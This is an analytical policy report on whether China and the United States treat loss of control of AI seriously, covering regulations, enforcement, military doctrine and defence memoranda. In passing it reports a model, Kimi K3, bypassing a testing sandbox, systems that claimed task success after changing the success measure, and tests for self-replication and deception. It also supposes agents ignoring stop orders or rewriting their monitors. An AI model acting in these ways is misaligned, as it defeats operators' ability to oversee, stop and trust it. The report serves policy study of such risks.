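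### Do the scientists speak for the leaders?

Some of China's most prominent scientists are worried about advanced AI. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and has called for attention to existential risks. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction in the near or distant future. He has also said a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. At a panel with US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe.

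Both men help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which MIRI describes as the country's AI safety institute. Xue Lan does too, but the remark MIRI quotes from him on the Sanders panel is milder and concerns fragmented international agreements. Their position gives them some access to officials but doesn't show that officials agree with them. MIRI chose its quotations to show that China is willing to cooperate, so they are a poor guide to how common such views are.

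The scientists don't always put loss of control first either. In April 2026 Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers in London, and their joint statement called on countries to cooperate against cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports their warning that groups with little technical skill might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. Chen, the security minister, put a similar danger second on his list.

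The strongest evidence that the leaders themselves are concerned is what they say to one another. Arcesati reports that Xi had already warned about loss of control in January 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the party. He was talking about future technologies in general, and outsiders see only summaries of such sessions. Still, he was speaking to the officials who would have to act, and had no foreign delegates to impress.

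Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group says Chinese officials' view of AI safety has changed in the past few years. When Chinese models lagged behind American ones, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought that regulating applications was enough. Xi gave safety more attention in July, both in Shanghai and at a national science conference a few days earlier. This would make sense if leaders have started to believe in the danger, because a country with weak models has little reason to fear losing control of them. But Lu points out that better models also give China more customers abroad to reassure, and she does not claim to know which motive matters more.

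### Speeches for the rest of the world

Zhang spoke at the UN and Ding at Davos. In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based there. Schaefer sees the organisation as a way for China to compete with the United States over global rules and to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. In that setting, a promise to keep AI under human control also serves as advertising for Chinese models, because a government choosing between them and American ones would like to hear that the Chinese ones are safe.

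Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, agrees that Washington was not the intended audience. She doubts that China would put respect for other cultures before its own political preferences, and cites Taiwan, which is developing a language model on local data to rely less on Chinese ones. The same doubt applies to control, because a government that sells AI abroad might promise foreign customers a way to shut a model down and still object when one of them wants to inspect it.

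The frameworks fit this explanation less well. Version 1.0 had a diplomatic purpose, since its drafters presented it as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and both versions came with official English translations. But the regulator released version 2.0 during China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. It could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly, where China instead presented a vague plan for cooperation on using AI. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, which they say makes it more likely to reflect what its drafters really think.

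### A complaint about American power

Xi also told the conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Ding made a similar complaint in warning about competition, as did Chen in describing a fourth risk. At the UN in September 2026, the Chinese diplomat Sun Lei urged caution over military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. A country that is behind in AI has an obvious interest in rules that restrain the country ahead, whether or not it fears losing control of the technology.

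Xi asked for faster innovation and fewer restrictions, however. If he only wanted to slow America down, he would probably have asked for a pause at the frontier, which would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. What he asked for would help China catch up, but it would also speed up the arrival of the powerful systems that he wants people to control. The speech looks more like an attempt to have both rapid progress and safety than a plan to slow America down. Sheehan and Singer took a similar view of the 2025 framework, judging that China was giving more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice.

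Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, interprets Chen's article more harshly. He told the New York Times that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest rather than a shared human cause. According to World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, Gao argued that Chen was telling Chinese companies and foreign rivals that China would not trade political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement. Chen's article appeared less than two weeks before Xi was due to meet President Trump in Washington.

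Under Gao's reading, a narrow agreement is possible. Two intelligence services that distrust each other could still both want a warning if an AI system escaped from a laboratory, much as hostile navies share distress signals. But an agreement that let American inspectors into Chinese data centres would raise the fears on Chen's list.

### Borrowed words

Much of the Chinese discussion uses terms that Western researchers and companies introduced. The Chinese news article *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (张, 2026), about AI that improves itself, draws heavily on recent texts by Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials could repeat these terms because they are fashionable, or because a company that has studied the problem for years persuaded them.

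Ma Xingjun of Fudan University, the main expert in that article, thinks that talk of an AI apocalypse is exaggerated and that AI is still essentially a tool. But he also fears that powerful agents could launch cyberattacks if people lost control of them. He may have taken the vocabulary from California, but he saw the problem in his own research on self-improving AI, where he found systems that reported finishing a task when they had really changed the measure of success.

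Version 2.0 of the framework also goes beyond the texts it was modeled on to address China's own situation. It covers open-source AI, an industry the Chinese government promotes, in what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of openly released weights. The framework warns that a flaw in a base model can spread to every product that other companies develop from it. If the flaw were a tendency to evade monitoring, thousands of products might share it. The framework offers little remedy beyond stronger assessment, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

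China's treatment of open models could reveal more about its motives. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some of them, and she can't tell whether the reason is fear of misaligned AI or fear that valuable know-how will leak abroad. If regulators blocked foreign downloads but let Chinese companies use the same model without new tests, fear of leaks would be the more likely reason. If they also held the model back at home until its developer had shown that operators could reliably shut it down, they would be giving up something useful because they feared losing control.

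## Do China's rules, spending and army match its statements?

Xi Jinping wants AI to stay under human control, but China's strictest AI rules cover what AI services show the public. Regulators enforce those rules against thousands of products a year. Regulators have so far issued mostly advice about AI agents that might escape their operators' control, while the government urges the whole economy to adopt agents quickly. The army has a similar conflict, because the party insists on commanding every weapon but also wants weapons that react faster than people can give orders.

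### The guidelines on agents

On 8 May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents. In the administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said that agents' high autonomy and wide permissions had created security risks, including "behavioral loss-of-control". The official was referring to products already in use, such as phone assistants.

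The guidelines, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, call for tools that make it easier to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. If an agent that orders supplies for a hospital started approving its own purchases, a monitor would have to detect the approvals, a supervisor would pause the agent, the payment system would block its orders, and staff would cancel the purchases it had already made. Recovery is often the hardest step, because the hospital can't delete a copy of the agent on a foreign server.

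The guidelines also divide decisions into those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent does alone and the final say over it. Regulators have not yet decided which category most decisions belong to. For example, an agent might be allowed to compare flights alone but need permission to buy a ticket, and the guidelines don't specify whether it could rebook a cancelled flight while its user was asleep.

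None of this binds developers yet. The guidelines' passage on improving the ability to stop improper behaviour is in a chapter on building up the technology, and it names no one who must act, no deadline and no penalty. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines "require" developers to make this improvement, but the Chinese text, which Sinocism prints beside an English translation, uses softer wording. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, calls the guidelines a policy document and notes that China has no dedicated rules for agents.

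Binding rules may come in sensitive sectors, where regulators plan to decide where companies may use agents, and to use registration, testing and product recalls. In office work and entertainment, they would mostly rely on companies to assess themselves. This division depends on where an agent is used rather than what it can do. A coding agent with access to a company's servers might count as office software, although it would be far better able to copy itself than an agent that reads X-rays.

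Geopolitechs sums up the attitude in the guidelines as "deploy first, govern along the way". Of the 38 items, 19 promote particular uses of agents, from crop breeding to court work, and ten deal with security, governance and self-regulation.

### A legal duty to stop

China's clearest legal duty to stop an AI system on command applies to virtual companions. Since 15 July 2026, a company offering a chatbot for ongoing emotional interaction has had to end the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and the chatbot may not keep talking to keep them there. If the company discovers a major safety risk, it must act, for example by restricting or suspending the service. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through these duties article by article.

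Regulators wrote China's AI companion rules to prevent emotional dependence. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. When a user leaves, the conversation ends but the model keeps running on the company's servers, so the duty to let users leave does little to control the model itself.

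The rules also exclude work assistants, customer service and scientific research. They require companion chatbots to let users leave, but they don't cover an agent that manages a company's email and bank account unless it also offers companionship.

Political content gets much more attention. China bars companion chatbots from inciting separatism or subversion of state power, promoting "historical nihilism" (the party's term for unwelcome accounts of its past) or violating socialist core values. Similar bans already covered generative AI. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) warns that China's growing influence could make it normal to treat political censorship as part of AI safety.

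Regulators published the companion rules in April, and the rules had a large effect before they came into force. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of the country's biggest technology companies, announced that they would suspend the popular custom agents and companions on their Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao services, and had withdrawn them by mid-July. CNA's *'Like my lover': Chinese users bid farewell to AI companions* describes users saving their chat histories and saying goodbye. The highest fine under the rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is trivial for companies of this size, so they probably cared more about the regulators' power to shut a service down, or thought the features weren't worth the cost of compliance. Beijing could presumably get similar results with a rule on agents that resist shutdown, if it wrote one.

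### Reviewing research before release

Less prominent rules on ethics review, which took effect in March 2026, come closer to addressing loss of control. They require universities, institutes and companies that develop AI to set up ethics committees. Outside experts must review some high-risk projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems used where they could endanger safety or health.

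These measures matter because they cover research. The 2023 rules on generative AI exclude research and development that the public can't access, and the law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the companion rules probably do too. If a model escaped during a laboratory's internal tests, neither set of rules would apply to it yet.

The ethics measures could partly fill this gap. Controllability is one of the principles that reviewers must apply, and Legal 500's example of a check is whether a model can withstand adversarial attacks. A model could pass that test and still fail to follow its operators' instructions. A general-purpose coding model may also never go to expert review, because it isn't designed for a dangerous setting such as a power station. Most projects that don't need expert review go only to a committee that the developer has set up.

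### Who enforces what

The Cyberspace Administration and its local offices do most of the enforcement. At the end of April 2026 the regulator began a four-month campaign against disinformation, harm to minors and low-quality AI content that it calls "digital swill". Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) adds that officials would check whether large models were registered and had safety review mechanisms.

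By early July 2026, Chinese officials had removed more than 14,000 illegal AI products, deleted over 6 million posts and shut down more than 26,000 accounts, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). In about two months of a 2025 campaign, they dealt with about 3,500 products, 960,000 items and 3,700 accounts, according to CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The 2026 totals were about four to seven times as large, although the two campaigns covered somewhat different offences.

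Enforcement also applies to well-known developers. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* links the July results to Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu, the company behind the MiniMax models. Digital Policy Alert classifies the investigation as content moderation.

Penalties seem to vary widely. In the 2025 campaign, Shanghai's regulator took down about 2,700 agents and penalised three services that had failed to register, while 82 large models in the city had registered (TechNode, *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms*, 2025). In April 2026, three online platforms that had broken the rules on labelling AI content faced inquiries, warnings and orders to correct the problem, and regulators penalised the individuals responsible (Xinhua, *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated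 content labeling violations*, 2026). A small developer may therefore lose its product while a large platform gets a chance to correct its violations. The national totals don't show how common this is, because they don't match penalties to offences. Local practice may also differ, since provincial offices review the safety assessments of companion services.

| Duty | Binding? | Main enforcers | Known enforcement |
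|---|---|---|---|
| Keep banned content out of public AI services | Yes | Cyberspace Administration and local offices | Mass removals in 2025 and 2026 |
| Register influential public services | Yes | Cyberspace Administration and local offices | Three services penalised in Shanghai |
| Label AI-generated content | Yes | Cyberspace Administration and local offices | Three platforms warned in April 2026 |
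| Protect users of AI companions | Yes, since July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration with other ministries | Big companies suspended features in advance |
| Submit some highly autonomous systems to expert review | Yes, since March 2026 | Industry ministry with other departments | No publicly known case |
| Detect, block and reverse improper behaviour by agents | No | Nobody yet | None |

Registration is the most likely place for China to add a safety test, and it already covers many developers. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reports that the regulator added 73 generative AI services to its list in late 2025 alone.

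### A law without a draft

A general AI law could make the advice on agents mandatory. China's legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026. On the day the agent guidelines came out, the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation". Legal 500 reports that no official draft has appeared. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law mentions risk prevention and security supervision for AI but does not set detailed duties for companies.

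One proposal from scholars, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. Licensing would give officials a reason to demand proof that developers can control their systems before going ahead. But the proposal has no legal force, and the government may leave the licence requirement out of any law it passes.

Security officials also want faster action. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for specific laws on AI research, development, use and oversight. Hoje Macau's *Responsável defende uso de IA para conter riscos* (2026) summarises an article in which Fu Xiaoqiang, who runs a research institute linked to the intelligence services, complained that "technology runs ahead and institutions behind". He was mostly worried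 about deepfakes, manipulation and foreign pressure, so a law that addressed those worries might do little about misaligned systems.

### Money for adoption

China's main domestic AI policy is AI Plus, which the State Council launched in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. It aims for more than 70% of relevant users to adopt agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027. Chongqing's AI plan for 2026–2030 aims for more than 90% by 2030. The agent guidelines set no comparable safety target, such as a share of agents that must pass a shutdown test.

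Cowhig points out that AI Plus is an umbrella strategy and "not a single funding program", so it has no single budget to compare with spending on safety. Ministries and cities carry it out through their own plans. The plan for industry, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), was signed by eight government bodies, including the agency that oversees state-owned companies. That agency can press factories to adopt AI in a way no American department could.

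The more widely a country uses AI agents, the more serious losing control of them would be. If a fault made one kind of agent ignore stop orders, a country that used it in a few offices could manage without it for a week. A country that used it for power dispatch, loan approvals and police work would find it much harder to switch off, even if the off switch worked. The guidelines propose agents for all three fields.

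The Chinese state funds some research on losing control of AI. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested recent models for self-replication, strategic deception and collusion between AI systems, among other risks, and reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that none had crossed its "red lines". These are tests for loss of control in the strict sense. No official figure shows how much China spends on such work, so it isn't possible to say whether safety gets 1% or 10% of public AI money.

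The China AI Safety and Development Association is weak evidence that the state would give anything up for safety, because it has no publicly known budget and no power to block a model. Its founders presented it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing universities, laboratories and institutes rather than a new agency with its own testing staff. It does give foreign governments someone to talk to.

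### Has Beijing ever held back a model?

No Chinese authority is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a frontier model because it might escape human control. Regulators had at least one occasion to consider doing so in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. The Straits Times reports that the sandbox belonged to Britain's AI Security Institute, while The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* credits the finding to an American company, Frontier Security. Neither mentions any response by Chinese regulators.

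They might have responded in private. Public AI services that could influence opinion must register and undergo a security assessment before launch. An official could delay a launch by asking for more tests, and outsiders would see only a late release. But the government usually publicises its campaigns against AI products, and would have had good reason to publicise a case that proved Xi's commitment.

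Beijing has intervened firmly in AI for reasons other than loss of control. In April 2026, China's foreign investment review office blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to PolicyCN's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The decision deprived the owners of a sale and may have discouraged other investors. Acting despite these drawbacks is strong evidence that China cares who owns its agents, but it doesn't show whether China cares about being able to stop them.

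Some Chinese experts see little need to hold models back. Geopolitechs describes a common view that the scenarios American researchers fear depend on agents with "unlimited resources and unlimited permissions". On this view, people can always limit computing power, credit and access, and can turn the system off. These precautions are sensible, since an agent with a spending limit of 500 yuan can't rent a data centre. But they work only if the agent can't get around them, and Kimi K3 got past a sandbox, which is also a limit on access.

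Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, offered a different explanation. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged a need for balance. If he is right about the gap, the lack of Chinese delays may only show that Chinese developers have had fewer systems risky enough to delay. His advice to speed up is harder to defend, because a developer that waits to feel the danger before preparing may have to develop its controls during an emergency.

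Officials have continued to issue warnings. In version 3.0 of the safety framework, released in September 2026, they point to a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and ask whether it could exceed human control. But according to the Korea Times column, Beijing also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

### The party commands the gun

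China's army, the People's Liberation Army, belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the state. In 1938 Mao Zedong laid down the principle that the party commands the gun, and the gun must never command the party. Xi chairs the party commission that runs the armed forces, and political commissars share authority with military commanders throughout the ranks. Party committees in each unit make the major decisions collectively.

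A weapon that chose its own targets would fit badly into this system. A commissar can overrule an officer in a meeting, but he can't do much about a decision that a drone makes in half a second. Soldiers also spend many hours on political education, which has no real equivalent for a trained model. A party that fears disobedient officers should therefore be slow to trust a machine whose reasoning it can't follow.

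The same fear can also make AI more attractive. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, until then one of the army's two most senior generals. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years that some commanders suffer from "five incapables", meaning they can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Horowitz thinks such distrust makes military algorithms attractive to autocrats. Fu, the head of the intelligence-linked institute, wants both stronger central party leadership over national security and a nationwide AI network to detect threats in real time, and evidently sees no conflict between them.

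### Faster than orders

The army's doctrine pushes towards more independent machines. Chinese strategists expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up or takes over much of the work of finding targets, planning attacks and controlling weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described this kind of war as "on the horizon".

In a drone swarm, acting quickly conflicts with keeping humans in command. A Chinese state-owned electronics company flew 119 small fixed-wing drones together in 2017, and a wartime swarm could be larger. If one operator had to approve a target for each of 100 drones and took five seconds over each, the last drone would wait more than eight minutes. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would fly almost 14 kilometres in that time. The army could add operators, let one person approve a target for the whole swarm, or let the drones choose. If the enemy jammed the radio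 link, only drones that could act without an operator would still be useful, and the army could not call them back.

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Autonomous vehicles were among the main purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined almost 3,000 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that state-owned defence companies were still important suppliers, but that private firms and civilian universities were also winning contracts. Contract notices show what the military wants to buy, but they rarely show whether it tests how a system responds to a stop order,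 or whether a failed test would end the purchase.

Military specialists' own writing gives a better idea of their doubts. In another CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. The Chinese experts described obstacles including poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and systems too unreliable for commanders to trust. This is some evidence that the army won't accept every system that might give it an advantage.

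But most of these experts worried more that AI would fail in battle, for example by mistaking a decoy for a tank, than that a capable system would pursue its own goals. Better data and testing would answer their objections and make the army more willing to delegate to AI. An author may also stress a weakness to win money for fixing it, and the officers who buy weapons don't have to follow journal articles. The articles in Bresnick's sample predate the AI agents that now alarm regulators.

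China's diplomatic statements place few limits on its army. In 2018 it told a UN meeting on conventional weapons that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its position paper counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if it had several features at once, including that nobody could stop it once it started and that it killed indiscriminately. Few generals would want such a weapon. A swarm that chose its own targets but had a working recall signal would remain legal under the ban. Xi's 2024 promise to President Biden applies only to nuclear weapons.

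## How much risk does US defence policy accept?

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his commanders and senior officials that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wrote this under the heading "Speed Wins" in his AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. His reasoning resembles the threshold formula, in which an actor moves if it fears a rival's victory more than its own accident, but he gave no probabilities.

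Hegseth never mentioned loss of control, and he didn't order anyone to test whether operators can stop an AI system or to report it when they can't. The memorandum's classified annex might contain such orders, but he mentioned it only as a source of special initiatives that he also wanted to speed up.

### What "imperfect alignment" means

To AI researchers, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If Hegseth was using the word in this sense, he told the American military to accept some misalignment for the sake of speed. But people in large organisations also call themselves "aligned" when they agree on a plan, and he may only have meant that commanders shouldn't wait for every office to agree.

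His wording elsewhere supports the second reading. He uses forms of the word twice more, describing his order as "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and demanding that older guidance "aligns with" the memorandum. The sentences around the disputed phrase are about learning speed and adoption rates, not how models behave. But the phrase appears in a strategy about AI, and officials who deal with AI companies would know the technical sense. He seems slightly more likely to mean agreement among offices.

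The two readings have similar consequences. Suppose a planning agent ignores two stop orders in a trial. The test office wants three more weeks to find out why, but the project's manager wants to deploy the agent now. If the manager can deploy it without the office's agreement, the army gets an agent with an unexplained fault. Offices that test and certify systems are the most likely to object to a fast schedule, so overriding them means accepting more risk from the AI itself.

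Hegseth also made the comparison for all military AI, and his strategy covers both chatbots that summarise travel rules and software that helps to choose targets. Speed may well matter more than alignment for such a chatbot, but that is a much bolder claim to make about targeting software.

### Thirty days to deploy

Hegseth ordered the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for the military to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this a main criterion for buying them. A company that wanted 60 days to test a military version would therefore be at a disadvantage against one that could deliver in 20.

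A fault that appears only when a model has access to secret networks or battle plans could escape notice during its first month in public. Public release provides some testing, since millions of people may have tried a model before the army gets it, but they will have used it for tasks like homework and computer code, without such access. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, GenAI.mil, is meant to give models to three million civilian and military staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for managing battles, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

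A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" under the department's research chief can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes testing and certification. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing among the obstacles. But the sentence could also mean that he wants to help testers work faster, so staff could cite it either to skip a test or to request money for a new test range.

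The measures of success are clearer. Managers of the leading projects must report every month on how fast they deploy, and the AI office ranks a longer list of projects by "speed and impact". A project will fall in that ranking if its manager holds back a system because its stop command is unreliable, and may rise if the manager deploys it anyway. The public text contains no measure to balance this, such as the share of systems that pass a shutdown test.

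A memorandum Hegseth signed in September 2026, on weapons and sensors against drones, writes the same preference into procedure. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, so an official who is unsure will find it easier to say yes. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. However, officials may give temporary approval only if testing points to low or manageable risk.

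The January strategy also gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI services. Under this term a supplier may not forbid military uses that the law allows. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* predicted tension between the term and the safety guardrails and usage policies that AI companies commonly apply. It also expected the department to keep requiring strict cybersecurity and ways for operators to oversee and control the systems they use.

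### The rule for autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote in a letter to Hegseth that the directive's procedures are supposed to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, resist enemy tampering and allow people to end their use.

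The directive also requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each target. An officer might exercise her judgement by deciding where and for how long a swarm may hunt for tanks, and leave the drones to choose which tanks to attack. If a weapon can't finish within the limits its operators have set, it must stop or ask for more instructions. This partly solves the problem of a jammed radio link, because the drones would stop by themselves even if nobody could recall them.

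Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before deployment, as the Department of Defense explained when it revised the directive in 2023. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. A drone that chooses its own human targets is allowed if it meets the requirements and the reviewers approve it.

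The January strategy may weaken these reviews, because the directive is department policy, not statute, and on a literal reading the Barrier Removal Board could waive it. A board under the research chief might be unwilling to overrule a directive that the deputy secretary approved, and no such waiver is publicly known. But the research chief's roles now conflict, since he sits on the first review and also oversees the board that removes obstacles.

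The directive's account of what can go wrong is also narrow. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 version's causes of failure, which include human error, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors and cyberattack. The list is explicitly incomplete, but the quoted causes do not include a system pursuing a goal nobody gave it. A tester working through them would jam a drone's radio and try to hack it, but might not check whether its model behaves differently when it detects a test.

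Most scenarios for losing control of AI involve general-purpose agents that can write code, move money or copy themselves, rather than weapons. An agent that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon if a person orders the strike, even if that person approves every recommendation without reading it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that links the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

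A less prominent rule covers part of this gap. Since 8 September 2026, a person must review and approve AI-written changes to software functions that are critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also treat AI-written code as unverified and record which models they used. If a coding agent rewrote the program that monitors it, a person would presumably have to approve the change, but the rule would offer less protection if the agent made the change secretly.

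### A presidential order for steerable AI

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the military a broader instruction to keep AI under control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires all AI in national security work to be designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers call alignment. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

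Five months after Hegseth told the military to accept imperfect alignment, the president demanded something much like alignment from every AI system the military adopts. He also told agencies to prioritize research on these qualities, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. A test range will follow if Congress funds it.

The order to hurry is at least as prominent. Trump wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The memorandum doesn't settle what an agency should do when the two conflict. If a new model is twice as good at finding submarines but operators need a full day to correct it when it goes wrong, an official could cite the president's words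 to justify either deploying it or holding it back.

One clause about control could even make an emergency harder to handle. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or enemy can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier switching off its model in the middle of a battle, but it also means that a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the model off without approval. A ten-minute delay would do little harm, but if the model runs on a secret network and approval takes three days, the people who understand the fault best will have to wait.

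Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS, the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in late July and urged the department to tighten its definitions. The department appears not to have published a new version by early December, although it could have changed its practice without publishing one.

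Gallego feared that a rushed revision would weaken testing. He warned of friendly fire, and of enemies who might trick a hastily deployed weapon into killing civilians so that an ally would expel American troops. Five of his six questions to Hegseth are about accidents, manipulation or civilian harm, and the other is about whether allies have been briefed on autonomous weapons on their territory. Even as a critic of the policy, he did not ask what would happen if a system resisted its own operators, which would be loss of control in the strict sense.

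### Nuclear weapons and general intelligence

American policy is most explicit about nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Biden and Xi likewise promised in Lima in November 2024 to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people.

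Both leaders gave up little by making the promise, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The promise has no inspections or penalties, and it doesn't cover the information a president would act on. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports that 200 missiles are incoming, and the president has ten minutes to respond. If he orders a counterattack, a human has made the decision, so nobody has broken the promise.

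Biden's government had a wider rule for American forces. Its 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which covers warnings as well as launches. In October 2024, a framework issued with Biden's national security memorandum on AI forbade agencies to remove people from either step. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include that framework. The new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so it doesn't replace the ban. The ban may survive in classified rules or in the nuclear forces' procedures, and the declaration by Congress is still law.

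In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress also ordered the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must study the path towards artificial general intelligence and propose policies for adopting such systems and reducing their risks. Its report is due in early 2027. It can advise but cannot stop a project. The deputy secretary co-chairs the committee and also receives the monthly reports on how fast AI projects are moving.

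### What ten project officials said

The best public evidence of how the military applies its own guidance comes from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The Defense Department has more than 300 AI projects, and the office surveyed ten officials, each responsible for a different AI weapon or tool. Some of these systems identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the findings, published on 14 October.

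Six officials said their teams had found risks in using their system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which encourage real-time monitoring. Three didn't know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Without monitoring, a system can hardly be "controllable" in the president's sense, because nobody would know when to correct it.

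Ten projects are too few to give a reliable picture of 300, and some were at an early stage, when a manager might reasonably not yet know who will do the monitoring. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. The head of the review, Alissa Czyz, pointed out that the principles are in a memo, not binding instructions.

The staff shortage is harder to excuse. The office that helps teach the principles had permission in 2023 to employ ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The investigators thought the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Seven more staff would cost almost nothing relative to a defence budget, so money can't be the main reason for the vacancies.

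### The quarrel with Anthropic

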